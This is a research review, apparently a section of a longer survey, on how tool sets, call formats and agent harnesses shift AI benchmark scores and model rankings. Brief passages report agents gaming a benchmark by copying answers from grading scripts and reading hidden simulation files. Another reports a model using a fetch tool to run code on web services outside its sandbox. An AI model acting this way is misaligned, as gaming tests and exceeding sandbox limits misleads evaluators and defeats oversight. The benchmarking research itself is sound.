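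This overlap looks larger than it would with only one chance to match. The paper's figures for each benchmark imply that DeepEyesV2 without tools solved about 85% of the problems it had solved with them. It failed the other 15% but solved a similar number that it had failed with tools, so its average barely changed.

In the runs where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the gains and losses were also almost equal. It was right where the no-tools agent was wrong in 9.3% of these runs, and wrong where the no-tools agent was right in 9.4%. Both were right in 52.3% and both were wrong in 29.0%.

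A second model, Qwen3-VL-30B, labeled what each tool call contributed, and people checked 40% of the labels. For DeepEyesV2, tools most often confirmed what the agent had already inferred on text questions (63.6% of runs) and chart questions (56.6%). On real-world images, tool output contributed nothing usable in 63.7% of runs. Even where a tool's information was labeled new and correct, the no-tools agent solved 59.7% of the problems.

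The tools did not shorten the model's output either. DeepEyesV2 wrote an average of 445 tokens per question with tools and 413 without them, while the text-only reasoner averaged 275.

The results for Thyme are harder to interpret because it called a tool in only 804 runs, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2 on the same benchmarks. Most of the problems it solved with tools available therefore involved no tool call, so a 96% overlap is not surprising.

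Switching off Thyme's tools probably also changed how the model reasoned, because it was instructed not to write code. Its MathVerse score fell by 5.7 points without tools, a net loss of about 220 questions. But it had called a tool in only 123 runs across all six mathematics benchmarks, so missing tools can't explain the whole drop.

### The effect of the call and the effect of the result

DeepEyesV2 depended more on making the tool call than on receiving its result. Its answers matched the full run (both right or both wrong) on 83% to 94% of questions with the result removed and 78% to 93% with the call removed, depending on the area. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned the pattern of calling tools better than how to use their results.

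Another possible explanation is that a call contains the agent's code, and writing out a calculation can help a model reason even if the program never runs. A result without its call may also be confusing, like a number with no label. On five of the six benchmarks in the table, DeepEyesV2 did worse with only the results than with no tools. The experiment separates calls from results, but a low result-only score doesn't prove that the results were useless.

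Thyme showed the opposite pattern, with slightly closer matches when only the result remained. This is weak evidence. The edits could directly affect fewer than 1% of its mathematics runs, but about 10% of the answers changed between right and wrong, so most of those changes must come from ordinary variation between runs or some other difference in the set-up. Variation between runs is probably also why some problems seemed to need tools.

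The findings apply to two agents and to questions that already come with the image. They show that a correct answer after a tool call isn't evidence that the call was needed. Image tools can still be useful, since similar tools more than doubled the Chartography scores of three Claude models.

### Different tools under the same name

Scores with tools also depend on what each tool lets the model do, which the tool's name doesn't fully specify. During internal testing, Anthropic found that a model could use a fetch tool that accepted any address to run its own JavaScript on web services outside the sandbox and make any web request. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic therefore limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results. The description of the Opus 5 test mentions no such limit, so "web fetch" may have allowed more in that test.

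A search tool can vary even more. Li Auto's MindGPT-ov team, which built an image-and-text agent called *MindWatcher* (2025), tested one agent with three search engines:

| Search engine | Basketball, English | Basketball, Chinese | Football, English | Football, Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sogou | 2.5% | 15.2% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Bing | 13.9% | 20.3% | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
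| Quark | 20.3% | 39.2% | 28.6% | 55.4% | 34.8% |

Changing the search engine quadrupled the average score, a larger effect than changing the retriever had in BrowseComp-Plus. With every engine, the tool took a text query and returned the titles and summaries of the top ten results.

However, the test covered only one agent and two sports, and allowed only retrieval. The percentages are consistent with 79 basketball and 56 football questions in each language, or 270 in all. If the Chinese questions are translations of the English ones, as the equal numbers suggest, there were only 135 different questions. Finding sports news also depends heavily on how quickly and fully a search engine indexes particular sites, so the gaps could be much smaller for questions about history or chemistry.

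Quark came first and Sogou last in all four groups of the team's data, although the team concludes that no engine is best everywhere. The margins varied, with Quark leading Bing by 6 points on English basketball questions and by 32 on Chinese football questions. The agent's training may also matter, since the team noticed that agents adapt their search habits to the engine they train with.

### Separating skill from access

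When a model can't do a task without a tool, the difference between its scores with and without the tool mostly measures access to the tool. The 142 sports questions in MindWatcher's own benchmark are close to this case, because they draw on news that a model may never have seen in training. GPT-5 mini answered 13.4% of them without tools and 80.3% with tools. Most of that 67-point gain comes from being able to look up the news.

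Skill at using tools is easier to see when two models score similarly without tools and then receive the same ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 17.6% of the same sports questions without tools, slightly more than GPT-5 mini. With tools, it answered only 37.3% correctly, 43 points below GPT-5 mini. Both models probably had the same tools, and if so, the gap mainly reflects how well they searched and used what they found.

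A larger gain from tools doesn't by itself mean that a model uses them more skilfully. On Chartography, Opus 5 gained more than either Fable model because it read charts less well without tools, and it still finished last of the three. The differences on Humanity's Last Exam are even harder to interpret, because they combine the effects of supplying missing facts, calculation, extra turns and any leaks that got past the checks. They show roughly how much a given set-up added to each model's score, but they can't be used to rank the models by skill with tools.

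Part of using tools well is deciding when to use them. On the full MindWatcher benchmark, GPT-5 mini answered nearly a sixth of the questions without calling any tool, and it got only 51.2% of those right. It had the same tools available for those questions as for the rest, so the low accuracy suggests it often answered from memory when it should have searched.

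## Experiments that swap one tool set for another

Evaluators usually have to decide which tools to allow, rather than whether to allow any, and a score without tools doesn't help with that decision. In the notation S(m, T, D), the useful experiment keeps the model m and the tasks D fixed and changes only the permitted tool set T. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026, and most compared a plain shell with a longer list of typed tools.

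### A shell against typed tools in office work

Mak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two workplace benchmarks. They used 174 tasks from The Agent Company, the simulated software firm, and 480 from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. They changed the interface but kept the model, task wording and stopping rules the same. In one version, the agent had a shell and a folder where it could save its own programs for later tasks. In another, the agent had no shell and used the typed tools through programmatic tool calling.

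| Interface | Agent Company, Opus 4.8 | Agent Company, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Typed tools and shell | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and saved programs | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |

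These scores include partial credit. Their 95% confidence intervals extend about 6 points either way on The Agent Company and 4 on APEX-Agents.

Agents with only the shell scored 21.8 to 24.5 points higher than agents with the typed tools on The Agent Company and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents, while using 19% to 72% fewer tokens. Comparing the results task by task gives more precise estimates. Averaged over both models, the shell's lead was 24.6 points (95% interval 20.6 to 29.0) on The Agent Company and 6.2 points (3.6 to 8.7) on APEX-Agents.

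Adding a shell to typed tools raised agents' scores by 24.1 and 5.9 points. Adding typed tools to a shell produced no detectable gain, with changes of −0.6 points (−3.0 to 1.9) and −0.2 points (−2.4 to 1.9). For these models and tasks, typed tools are therefore unlikely to add more than about two points when agents already have a shell.

The number of calls barely reflects this. On The Agent Company, agents made a median of 14.0 calls per task with typed tools and 12.8 with the shell. But each shell call bundled about four commands, so the agents ran very roughly 50 commands per task. On APEX-Agents, the median fell from 13.0 calls with typed tools to 7.5 with the shell. Shell calls there contained fewer commands but a median of 12 lines of code, because agents often put a whole Python program in one command.

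Giving Opus 4.8 the typed tools as well as the shell hardly changed its scores, but it made fewer shell calls. In tasks where it used the shell, its median number of shell calls fell from 11 to 6 on The Agent Company and from 8 to 3 on APEX-Agents.

### How much depends on the quality of the typed tools

The Agent Company has no typed tools for language models, so Mak and colleagues wrote the catalogue of 60. Of these, 54 operate the firm's online services and six read, list or write files. None of the 60 runs code, so an agent with only typed tools could edit a program but not test it. As one would expect, the shell's lead was largest on software engineering tasks.

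A fuller set of typed tools might have narrowed the shell's lead. On APEX-Agents, where the 20 typed tools came with the benchmark, that lead was only a quarter as large. But the tasks also differ, and many APEX-Agents failures came from misapplied professional rules or missed requirements, which a different interface would not fix.

Agents with a shell also rebuilt much of the catalogue. In the version with saved programs, ten of the 15 programs that agents used most on The Agent Company did jobs that typed tools already did, such as reading the firm's chat. Saving the programs brought no detectable gain, perhaps because a capable model can easily write a short program again.

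During development, some agents used the shell to copy answers from the grading scripts in the benchmark's public repository, or to read the files behind the simulated colleagues instead of messaging them. This problem did not arise with the typed tools. The team blocked the repository and encrypted the files before the reported runs. Any shortcut they missed would probably have raised only the scores of agents that had the shell.

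### Calling the same tools from a program

Programmatic tool calling, like a shell, lets the agent use loops and combine many operations, but the agent can act only through the catalogue. Compared with ordinary typed calls, it raised the average score by 3.5 points (0.8 to 6.2) on The Agent Company and changed it by −1.5 points (−3.9 to 0.9) on APEX-Agents. It still scored 21 points below the shell on The Agent Company and 8 points below it on APEX-Agents, so most of the shell's advantage probably came from what it let the agent reach rather than from combining steps in code.

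The comparison is imperfect because the models may have had less practice with this kind of program. On The Agent Company, only 65% of programmatic calls succeeded, compared with over 90% of calls in the other versions.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, isolated the call format more strictly. They ran 14 models on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model requests the right functions with the right arguments. Both versions used the same functions and differed only in how the model requested them.

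Eleven models did at least as well writing programs as making ordinary function calls. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8%, and Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% either way. But GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini fell by similar amounts. All three wrote the escape code for a line break where the program needed an actual line break, so their longer programs crashed whether or not they had chosen the right function.

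In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 began leaving out ordinary calls when a request needed about 70 of them at once, but it could list all 100 calls in a program. The functions in these tests only recorded their arguments, so the tests measured whether a model could write the calls, not whether it could use the results.

### Why some coding models need more than a shell

A shell alone was not always enough for programming tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models either a shell alone or a shell plus seven tools for handling files and fetching web pages. The models attempted the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the set-up with the seven added tools.

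| Model | SWE-bench, shell and tools | SWE-bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, shell and tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2%* | 13.5% | 3.4%* |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4%* | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4%* | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest Nemotron model lost more than half its successes without the file tools. It kept requesting tools that it had learned to use in training and no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a request, and its average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. A harness that explained the mistake and let the model try again might have saved some of those runs.

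The largest Nemotron model did better without the tools, and its cost on SWE-bench fell from $2.33 to $1.11 per task. It wrote code in bigger pieces, with the median size of its largest edit rising from 18 lines to 54, and it went back to files it had already edited less often.

Mistral's result depended on the task. When it had every tool, it used the shell for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench and 40% on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, a third of its shell-only runs ended without a single edit, compared with 1.2% when it had the file tools. Removing the other tools hurt Mistral more on the benchmark where it had used them more, but two benchmarks are too few to establish a general rule.

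Besides providing the seven tools, the version with tools checked Python files for errors after each edit, blocked changes to files that the agent hadn't read, and gave the agent different instructions. Fan and colleagues therefore measured the effect of the whole interface, and they used one run per task. On Terminal-Bench, the gains were five tasks for the largest Nemotron model and six for Mistral, and neither is statistically significant.

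### What a tool makes possible and how it is presented

Two tool sets have the same capability if an agent could in principle do the same things with either. They can still differ in presentation, meaning how the abilities are divided among tools, what arguments the tools take and how their descriptions are worded. *GenericAgent* (2026), for example, describes an agent with nine tools, one of which runs code and could in theory do every task alone. Its developers added the other eight to make common operations more efficient, not to extend what the agent can do.

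Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tried to change presentation while holding capability roughly constant. They ran three models ten times on each of 65 software issues with six set-ups, which makes 11,700 runs:

- **Shell only.**
- **Simple tools:** a shell plus tools for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files.
- **Plain-language search:** a shell plus a search tool that accepts ordinary questions, which a second copy of the model answers with shell searches.
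- **Python only:** the agent writes Python programs instead of shell commands.
- **Scratchpad:** a shell plus a place to write down thoughts.
- **Hypothesis list:** a shell plus a tool for recording possible causes of the bug.

The researchers examined 100 Python actions to check that Python added no new abilities. They found that 97 had a counterpart in the shell-only set-up and the other three had syntax errors.

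For each model, the share of runs that solved the issue stayed in a similar range across all six set-ups. How reliably the models solved the same issue changed more. Xu and colleagues measured this with

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of runs on an issue, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is the fraction of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, which the researchers then averaged over the issues.

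Suppose an agent solves one issue in all ten runs and another in none. Its solve rate and average pass^5 are both 50%. If it instead solves each issue in five of the ten runs, its solve rate is still 50%, but pass^5 falls to 1/252, or 0.4%.

The simple tools raised pass^9 for all three models: from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3-Coder 30B, from 26.6% to 28.0% for Kimi K2.5 and from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen probably gained most because it made the most mistakes in the shell. With the simple tools, its failed edits dropped from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Kimi's gain was small, but it remained when Xu and colleagues tripled the number of runs.

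Plain-language search led agents to read more of the relevant files. Sonnet 4.5 found 64% of them, up from 58%, but a larger share of the files it opened were irrelevant. The final repairs were about as varied as before. The scratchpad and the hypothesis list had little effect because the models mostly used them to repeat reasoning they would have written anyway.

Python made the runs shorter. Kimi took an average of 47 steps instead of 65, and the other two models showed larger drops. This matters for cost because the model rereads the whole history at every step. If the task description has Q tokens and the agent writes and receives W tokens in all, spread evenly over T steps, the total input is

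TQ + W(T − 1)/2

Kimi wrote and received about 37,000 tokens with either interface. By this formula, the number of tokens reread falls by roughly a quarter, from about 1.18 million to 0.86 million, only because there are fewer steps.

The simple tools cut Qwen's input tokens by 32% but raised those of Kimi and Sonnet by 20%. Kimi and Sonnet, the two stronger models, had been combining more operations in each shell command, and the simple tools split that work into separate steps.

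Removing a capability lowers scores far more than rearranging it. *SimuVerity* (2026) tests whether agents can build engineering models in the simulation program Simulink. On ten tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 78.5 with a full set of MCP tools and 7.9 when it could no longer run simulations. The researchers had picked tasks on which the agent did well, so some of the drop is regression to the mean, but that can't account for 70 points. Without any MCP tools, the agent scored 18.2, more than with all of them except simulation. It could apparently still run Simulink through batch scripts.

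*AutoformBench* (2026) has a similar result for translating advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Agents could manage without a dedicated search engine for Lean's library as long as they could search the library's files. The two tools for checking code could also partly replace each other. But with only file operations, agents had no way to check a proof, and both models tested solved just one of 72 problems.

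### When extra tools help web agents

Most of the experiments so far start from a shell. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) started from agents that click and type in a browser, then added tools that replace long series of clicks. They tested three existing agent designs on WebArena, a benchmark with copies of five kinds of website. People had developed the tools for one design, and language models had written them for the other two. The table shows success rates without and with the tools.

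| Model | Human-made tools (437 per site) | Tools by GPT-5 mini (8 per site) | Tools by GPT-4o (88 per site) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% → 49.9% | 52.9% → 50.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.3% → 38.9% | 46.2% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 27.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2% → 42.7% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 32.8% → 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6% → 31.2% | 35.3% → 40.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 10.1% → 22.5% | 24.4% → 28.6% | 11.0% → 13.1% |

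The human-made tools raised every model's score by 12 to 20 points. They send requests directly to the website's own programming interface and cover most of what the site can do. The two sets of model-written tools had much smaller effects, and GPT-5 did slightly worse with both. Two points is only about 15 tasks, so the small gains and losses may be due to chance.

Lou and colleagues conclude that model-written tools reliably help only models weaker than the one that wrote them. To test this, they had different models write the tools for two of the sites. With tools written by GPT-5, GPT-5 nano's score rose from 9.9% to 17.6% on one site and from 17.5% to 29.8% on the other, while GPT-5's score rose by about one percentage point on each. This fits the idea that the tools give weaker models knowledge of how to operate a site that the stronger model already has.

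The measured benefit of a tool depends on how good the rest of the agent is without it, and the large gains from human-made tools also reflect a weak starting point. With those tools, GPT-5 reached 49.9%, still below the 52.9% it scored in another agent design with only a browser. The weaker design gave the model no screenshots, and adding them reduced the benefit of the tools on a shop-management site from 10.9 points to 6.0.

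The tools raised the average number of tokens in all three designs, but reduced the number of steps only in the design with eight tools per site. With hundreds of tools, agents took extra steps to find and inspect them. Many of the tools GPT-4o wrote were so specific that no agent ever used them.

### Interference among many tools

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses "tool-space interference" for cases in which tools that work well separately make an agent less effective when combined. Suppose an agent can reach the code-hosting site GitHub through a browser, a terminal and an MCP server. It has to choose among them at every step, and they don't share state. If the agent switches to another branch in the browser, the terminal stays on the old one.

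The evidence is mostly a survey of 1,470 MCP servers, which shows how interference could arise but not how often it does. Most servers have four tools or fewer, but the largest has 256. The researchers found 775 tools whose names clash with those of other tools, and 32 servers offer a tool called "search". One tool returned an average of 557,766 tokens per call, more than many models could read at once. Tools also fail without reporting it, as GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results without an error flag described an error.

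Microsoft also cites an outside finding that large tool collections can lower some models' performance by up to 85%. Microsoft's page appears to date from 2025, and newer models probably handle them better, as MiniMax-M3 did with the full catalogue in DynamicMCPBench.

Overlap can matter even with few tools. *HyperTool* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a single tool that runs code and can call other tools from within that code. The model did better with that tool alone than when it could also call the other tools directly. The researchers think having to choose between two ways of acting burdened the model. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no such loss when Mak and colleagues gave them typed tools alongside a shell.

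### Why the results conflict

The studies largely agree that strong models score much lower when they lose their only way to do something, and that adding a second way seldom raises their scores, although it can change the cost. Results differ mainly because the models varied in skill and the agents started with different tools.

Xu and colleagues found that solve rates barely depended on how tools were presented, yet Nemotron-3 30B lost 15 points on SWE-bench without its file tools. These findings are compatible because a shell can in principle do everything the file tools do, but not every model can use it well enough. Qwen3-Coder 30B made many mistakes in the shell but could work in it. The Nemotron model often couldn't, so changing how its tools were presented also removed a capability. The harness made this worse by ending runs after the model requested missing tools.

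In office work, typed tools did not improve the scores of agents that already had a shell, but human-made tools raised browser agents' scores by 12 to 20 points. An agent with a shell can write a line of code to send a website's programming interface the same requests the tools send, which an agent that can only click and type cannot do. In MCPWorld, however, typed tools helped an agent that already had a shell and the screen, probably because some functions of desktop programs are hard to reach from a shell.

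Whether the interface appears to matter also depends on the measure. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, it made no apparent difference to solve rates, but it did affect token use and how consistently agents solved the same task. A company that pays for tokens or needs a task to succeed every time would therefore care which interface it used.

### The missing test of search and Python

No published experiment seems to have compared search and Python alone with a larger tool set that includes both, with the tasks and everything else unchanged. The closest is *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (Dang, Dao and Jiang, 2026), which compared a collection of 13 tools with one of 42 on 15 benchmarks, including a text-only version of GAIA. The table shows GPT-5 mini's GAIA scores, with the standard deviation over three runs. Without tools, the model scored 21.4%.

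| Agent design | 13-tool collection | 42-tool collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop of tool calls (ReAct) | 52.0% ± 3.5 | 55.9% ± 1.6 |
| Planner and executor (OctoTools) | 46.0% ± 2.5 | 53.5% ± 1.8 |
| Several cooperating agents | 53.9% ± 3.4 | 66.1% ± 2.4 |

Scores were higher with the larger collection in all three designs, but the gain ranged from 4 to 12 points even with the same model and questions. The 4-point gain is close to the variation between runs.

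The improvement can't be attributed to the number of tools alone. The larger collection also contained better versions of some tools, and Dang and colleagues present the results mainly as evidence that tool quality matters. They also chose a suitable subset of tools for each benchmark, so the agents didn't necessarily have all 13 or all 42. The smaller collection already included tools for tasks other than search and code, such as understanding images.

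The shell experiments suggest indirectly that if the Python interpreter has access to files and the internet, adding tools that only read documents or calculate would probably do little for the scores of today's strongest models. Tools that give a model access to something new could affect scores much more. Testing this would require tasks that weren't filtered to suit the shorter tool list.

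## How the tool set changes the ranking of models

Many people read benchmarks to find out which model is better. A change of tools can change the ranking only if some models' scores gain more than others. Statisticians call this an interaction between the model and the tools.

### When two models swap places

Suppose model A beats model B with the tool set T₁, and an evaluator switches to T₂. Each model's gain from the switch is

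g(m) = S(m, T₂, D) − S(m, T₁, D)

A's new lead is its old lead plus g(A) − g(B), so the models swap places if and only if

g(B) − g(A) > S(A, T₁, D) − S(B, T₁, D)

In other words, B's extra gain has to exceed A's original lead. The invented scores below show three possibilities.

| Effect of the new tools | A, before and after | B, before and after | A's lead, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
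| Both models gain 10 points | 60 → 70 | 55 → 65 | 5 → 5 |
| Both models succeed on a fifth of the tasks they used to fail | 60 → 68 | 55 → 64 | 5 → 4 |
| A gains 4 points and B gains 12 | 60 → 64 | 55 → 67 | 5 → −3 |

In the middle row, B gains more points because it had more failures to fix. But if the tools fix the same fraction f of every model's failures, A's lead shrinks to (1 − f) times its old size, so B can't overtake A. Unequal gains are therefore common and often leave the ranking unchanged. They matter most near the top of a leaderboard, where a small difference in gains can erase a one-point lead.

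### Why some models gain more than others

During training, a model learns to use particular tools and to call them in a particular format. When Patel and colleagues changed only the call format, GPT-4o went from beating GPT-5.6 Sol by about 10 points to trailing it by about 28.

In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, Mistral Medium 3.5 led the largest Nemotron model by 3 points on SWE-bench Verified when both had a shell and file tools. With only the shell, Mistral trailed by 24 points. The Nemotron model led on Terminal-Bench in both set-ups, so the same change of tools can reverse a ranking on one benchmark but not on another.

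Companies can also design a harness around their own models. Claude Code and Codex divide work among their tools differently, so comparing Claude in Claude Code with a GPT model in Codex changes both the tools and the model. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, suggests that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and then adjust the harness to suit Claude, an advantage that outside developers would struggle to copy. The paper's data can't show whether this has happened.

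Even when every model runs in the same harness, scores can depend on the programming interface that connects the harness to the model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports scores up to 3% higher on SWE-bench Verified through its newer interface than through the older one that many harnesses use. The developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the common standard. A harness that uses the common standard for every model may therefore put some at a disadvantage.

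### The same models in two harnesses

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000. Earlier evaluations had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

The team used two harnesses for the 165 public GAIA questions. One is its own Generalist Agent, in which the model acts by writing Python and can use web search, a page browser, a shell, file tools and a tool for asking about images. The other is Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, an agent built for web research. The table includes every model that ran in both harnesses with the same reasoning setting.

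| Model and reasoning setting | Generalist Agent | Open Deep Research | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 64.2% | 35.8% | −28.4 |
| o4-mini, low | 58.2% | 47.9% | −10.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.4% | 37.0% | −19.4 |
| o4-mini, high | 54.5% | 55.8% | +1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | 50.3% | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | 28.5% | −7.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% | 19.4% | −13.3 |
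| DeepSeek R1 | 30.3% | 24.9% | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% | 57.6% | +27.3 |

These nine rows form 36 pairs. Nineteen pairs have the same order in both harnesses, 16 have the opposite order, and one is tied in the Generalist Agent.

Claude Opus 4 rises from joint last with the Generalist Agent to first with Open Deep Research, but the reasoning setting makes this result hard to interpret. Opus 4 scored 64.8% in the Generalist Agent with high reasoning, a setting the team never ran in Open Deep Research. Comparing that score with the 57.6% Opus 4 reached in Open Deep Research without high reasoning would suggest that Open Deep Research lowered its score by seven points. When the reasoning setting is the same, Open Deep Research appears to raise the score by 27 points.

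The largest change in the table, from the matched comparison, is also the least reliable because Opus 4's score of 30.3% looks too low. On two other benchmarks, high reasoning did not improve Opus 4's score in the same harness. The leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page shows that Opus 4 scored 34%, 28% and 31% on the three difficulty levels, compared with 72%, 67% and 42% with high reasoning. Scores this similar across levels suggest that many attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the questions. The provider may have rejected requests that exceeded its usage limits, which Kapoor and colleagues warn can show up as wrong answers.

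The swap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 is more convincing because it appears in two separate pairs of runs. Sonnet led by 6.7 points in the Generalist Agent and trailed by 13.3 in Open Deep Research. With high reasoning, it led by 14.5 points in the first and trailed by 14.5 in the second. GPT-4.1's score hardly changed between the two agents.

### Other benchmarks on the leaderboard

The ranking of two models also depended on the tools in Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. Kapoor and colleagues ran it with SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and with Browser-Use, which operates the browser through automation software. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning in SeeAct (42.3% to 30.3%) but lower in Browser-Use (32.0% to 39.3%).

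All four Claude set-ups scored 3 to 10 points higher in Browser-Use than in SeeAct. GPT-5, o3 and both o4-mini set-ups scored 10 to 13 points higher in SeeAct. The paper concludes that OpenAI's models suit SeeAct, but GPT-4.1 scored 6 points higher in Browser-Use, so the harness that suits a model cannot be reliably inferred from its maker.

The largest gaps come from 50 SWE-bench issues. In SWE-Agent, a harness with its own commands for editing code, o4-mini with low reasoning tied with Claude Opus 4.1 at 54%. In the Generalist Agent, o4-mini scored 6% and Opus 4.1 scored 42%. o3 fell from 46% in SWE-Agent to zero in the Generalist Agent. The Generalist Agent also has a shell and a file editor, so a problem with the required format or the set-up seems a more likely cause of the zero than a missing tool.

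On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, comparing the two harnesses comes closer to testing the effect of tools. One only prompts the model for a solution, while the other also provides a Python interpreter and Wikipedia search. With the tools, o3 solved six problems instead of three, and o4-mini with low reasoning solved three instead of six. This reversed their ranking, but with 65 problems and one run each, a difference of three problems could easily be luck. The tools had a clearer effect on cost, which rose from $1.74 to $46.30 for o4-mini.

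### How much the harness explains

Gundlach and colleagues analysed a later copy of the leaderboard, with 18 models. They measured how well rankings survived a change of harness with Kendall's τ, which is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For GAIA, τ was 0.17, so about 58% of pairs of models kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Rankings stayed mostly the same on SciCode, but on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the rankings from two of the harnesses were negatively correlated.

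These figures depend on how the analysis treats reasoning settings. When a model had run in a harness both with high reasoning and with no stated setting, Gundlach and colleagues kept the better score. Applying the same rule to the earlier GAIA results means comparing Opus 4 with high reasoning in one harness to Opus 4 with no stated setting in the other. Eight models remain, and 22 of their 28 pairs (79%) keep their order, which makes the ranking look fairly stable. With matched settings, only 19 of the 35 untied pairs (54%) kept their order, which makes it look close to random.

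The harness also had a large effect on cost. In the most extreme cases, a specialised harness matched the Generalist Agent's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that technical progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold per year, so this saving equals roughly two years of progress. For a single model, the gap can be smaller but still large. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, o4-mini with low reasoning scored 27.4% for $3.95 in a specialised harness and 19.6% for $77.32 in the Generalist Agent.

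To compare the importance of harness and model, Gundlach and colleagues fitted an equation of the form

log(S / (1 − S)) = a + b × log(cost) + benchmark effect + error

where S is the score as a fraction. The left side stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point is often harder to achieve. Cost and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation in scores, after an adjustment for the number of terms in the equation. Adding a separate effect for each harness improved the fit more than adding one for each model.

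The equation includes cost, and better models often cost more per token, so the cost term probably absorbs some of the difference between models. The result therefore doesn't mean that the harness matters more than the model for accuracy. The equation also gives each harness the same effect on every model, so it describes how harnesses shift scores in general but can't show whether changing the harness lets one model overtake another.

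The harness effects also reflect much besides the tools, such as the instructions, the memory and any calls to other models, and Gundlach and colleagues could not separate these parts. The gaps between harnesses are best read as only rough upper limits on the tools' effect, because a harness with better tools but worse instructions might show no gap at all.

A leaderboard can also underrate a model until someone finds a harness that suits it. In a December 2025 post on the team's page *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*, Kapoor declared that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved CORE-Bench when run in Claude Code. The team had published results for the model a week earlier, but changed its assessment after the researcher Nicholas Carlini told it about an updated harness.

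### When the harness does the work

A harness can erase a ranking of models even when the tools stay the same. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with ComtradeBench, the researchers' own benchmark. The agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service, always with the same three tools for reading the task, fetching a page of records and submitting the result.

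In the original version, the harness retried failed requests, removed duplicate records and submitted the data. On one task, seven models had identical, fully correct submissions. The team then reran the task and left all of this work to the models. Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still got everything right, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

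The helpful harness therefore made no difference to the scores of the four strongest models and added a full point to those of the two weakest. This is an extreme interaction between harness and model, although it made models tie instead of trading places. Part of the gap also reflects a specific difficulty with writing out the data. Llama could fetch most of the records in another version of the benchmark, but submitted an empty file when it had to write out the cleaned data itself.

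### How much reordering can be noise

Zhang and colleagues also tested three models on 15 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. The benchmark comes with four harnesses, which differ in how they prompt the model and process its tool calls. "Few-shot" adds worked examples, "ReAct" has the model write its reasoning before each action, and "Act" leaves that reasoning out. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in a single run.

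| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.400 to 0.667 on the same tasks. It tied for first place under Act and came last under ReAct. But only Haiku and GPT-4o swapped places, and neither ever led the other by more than one task.

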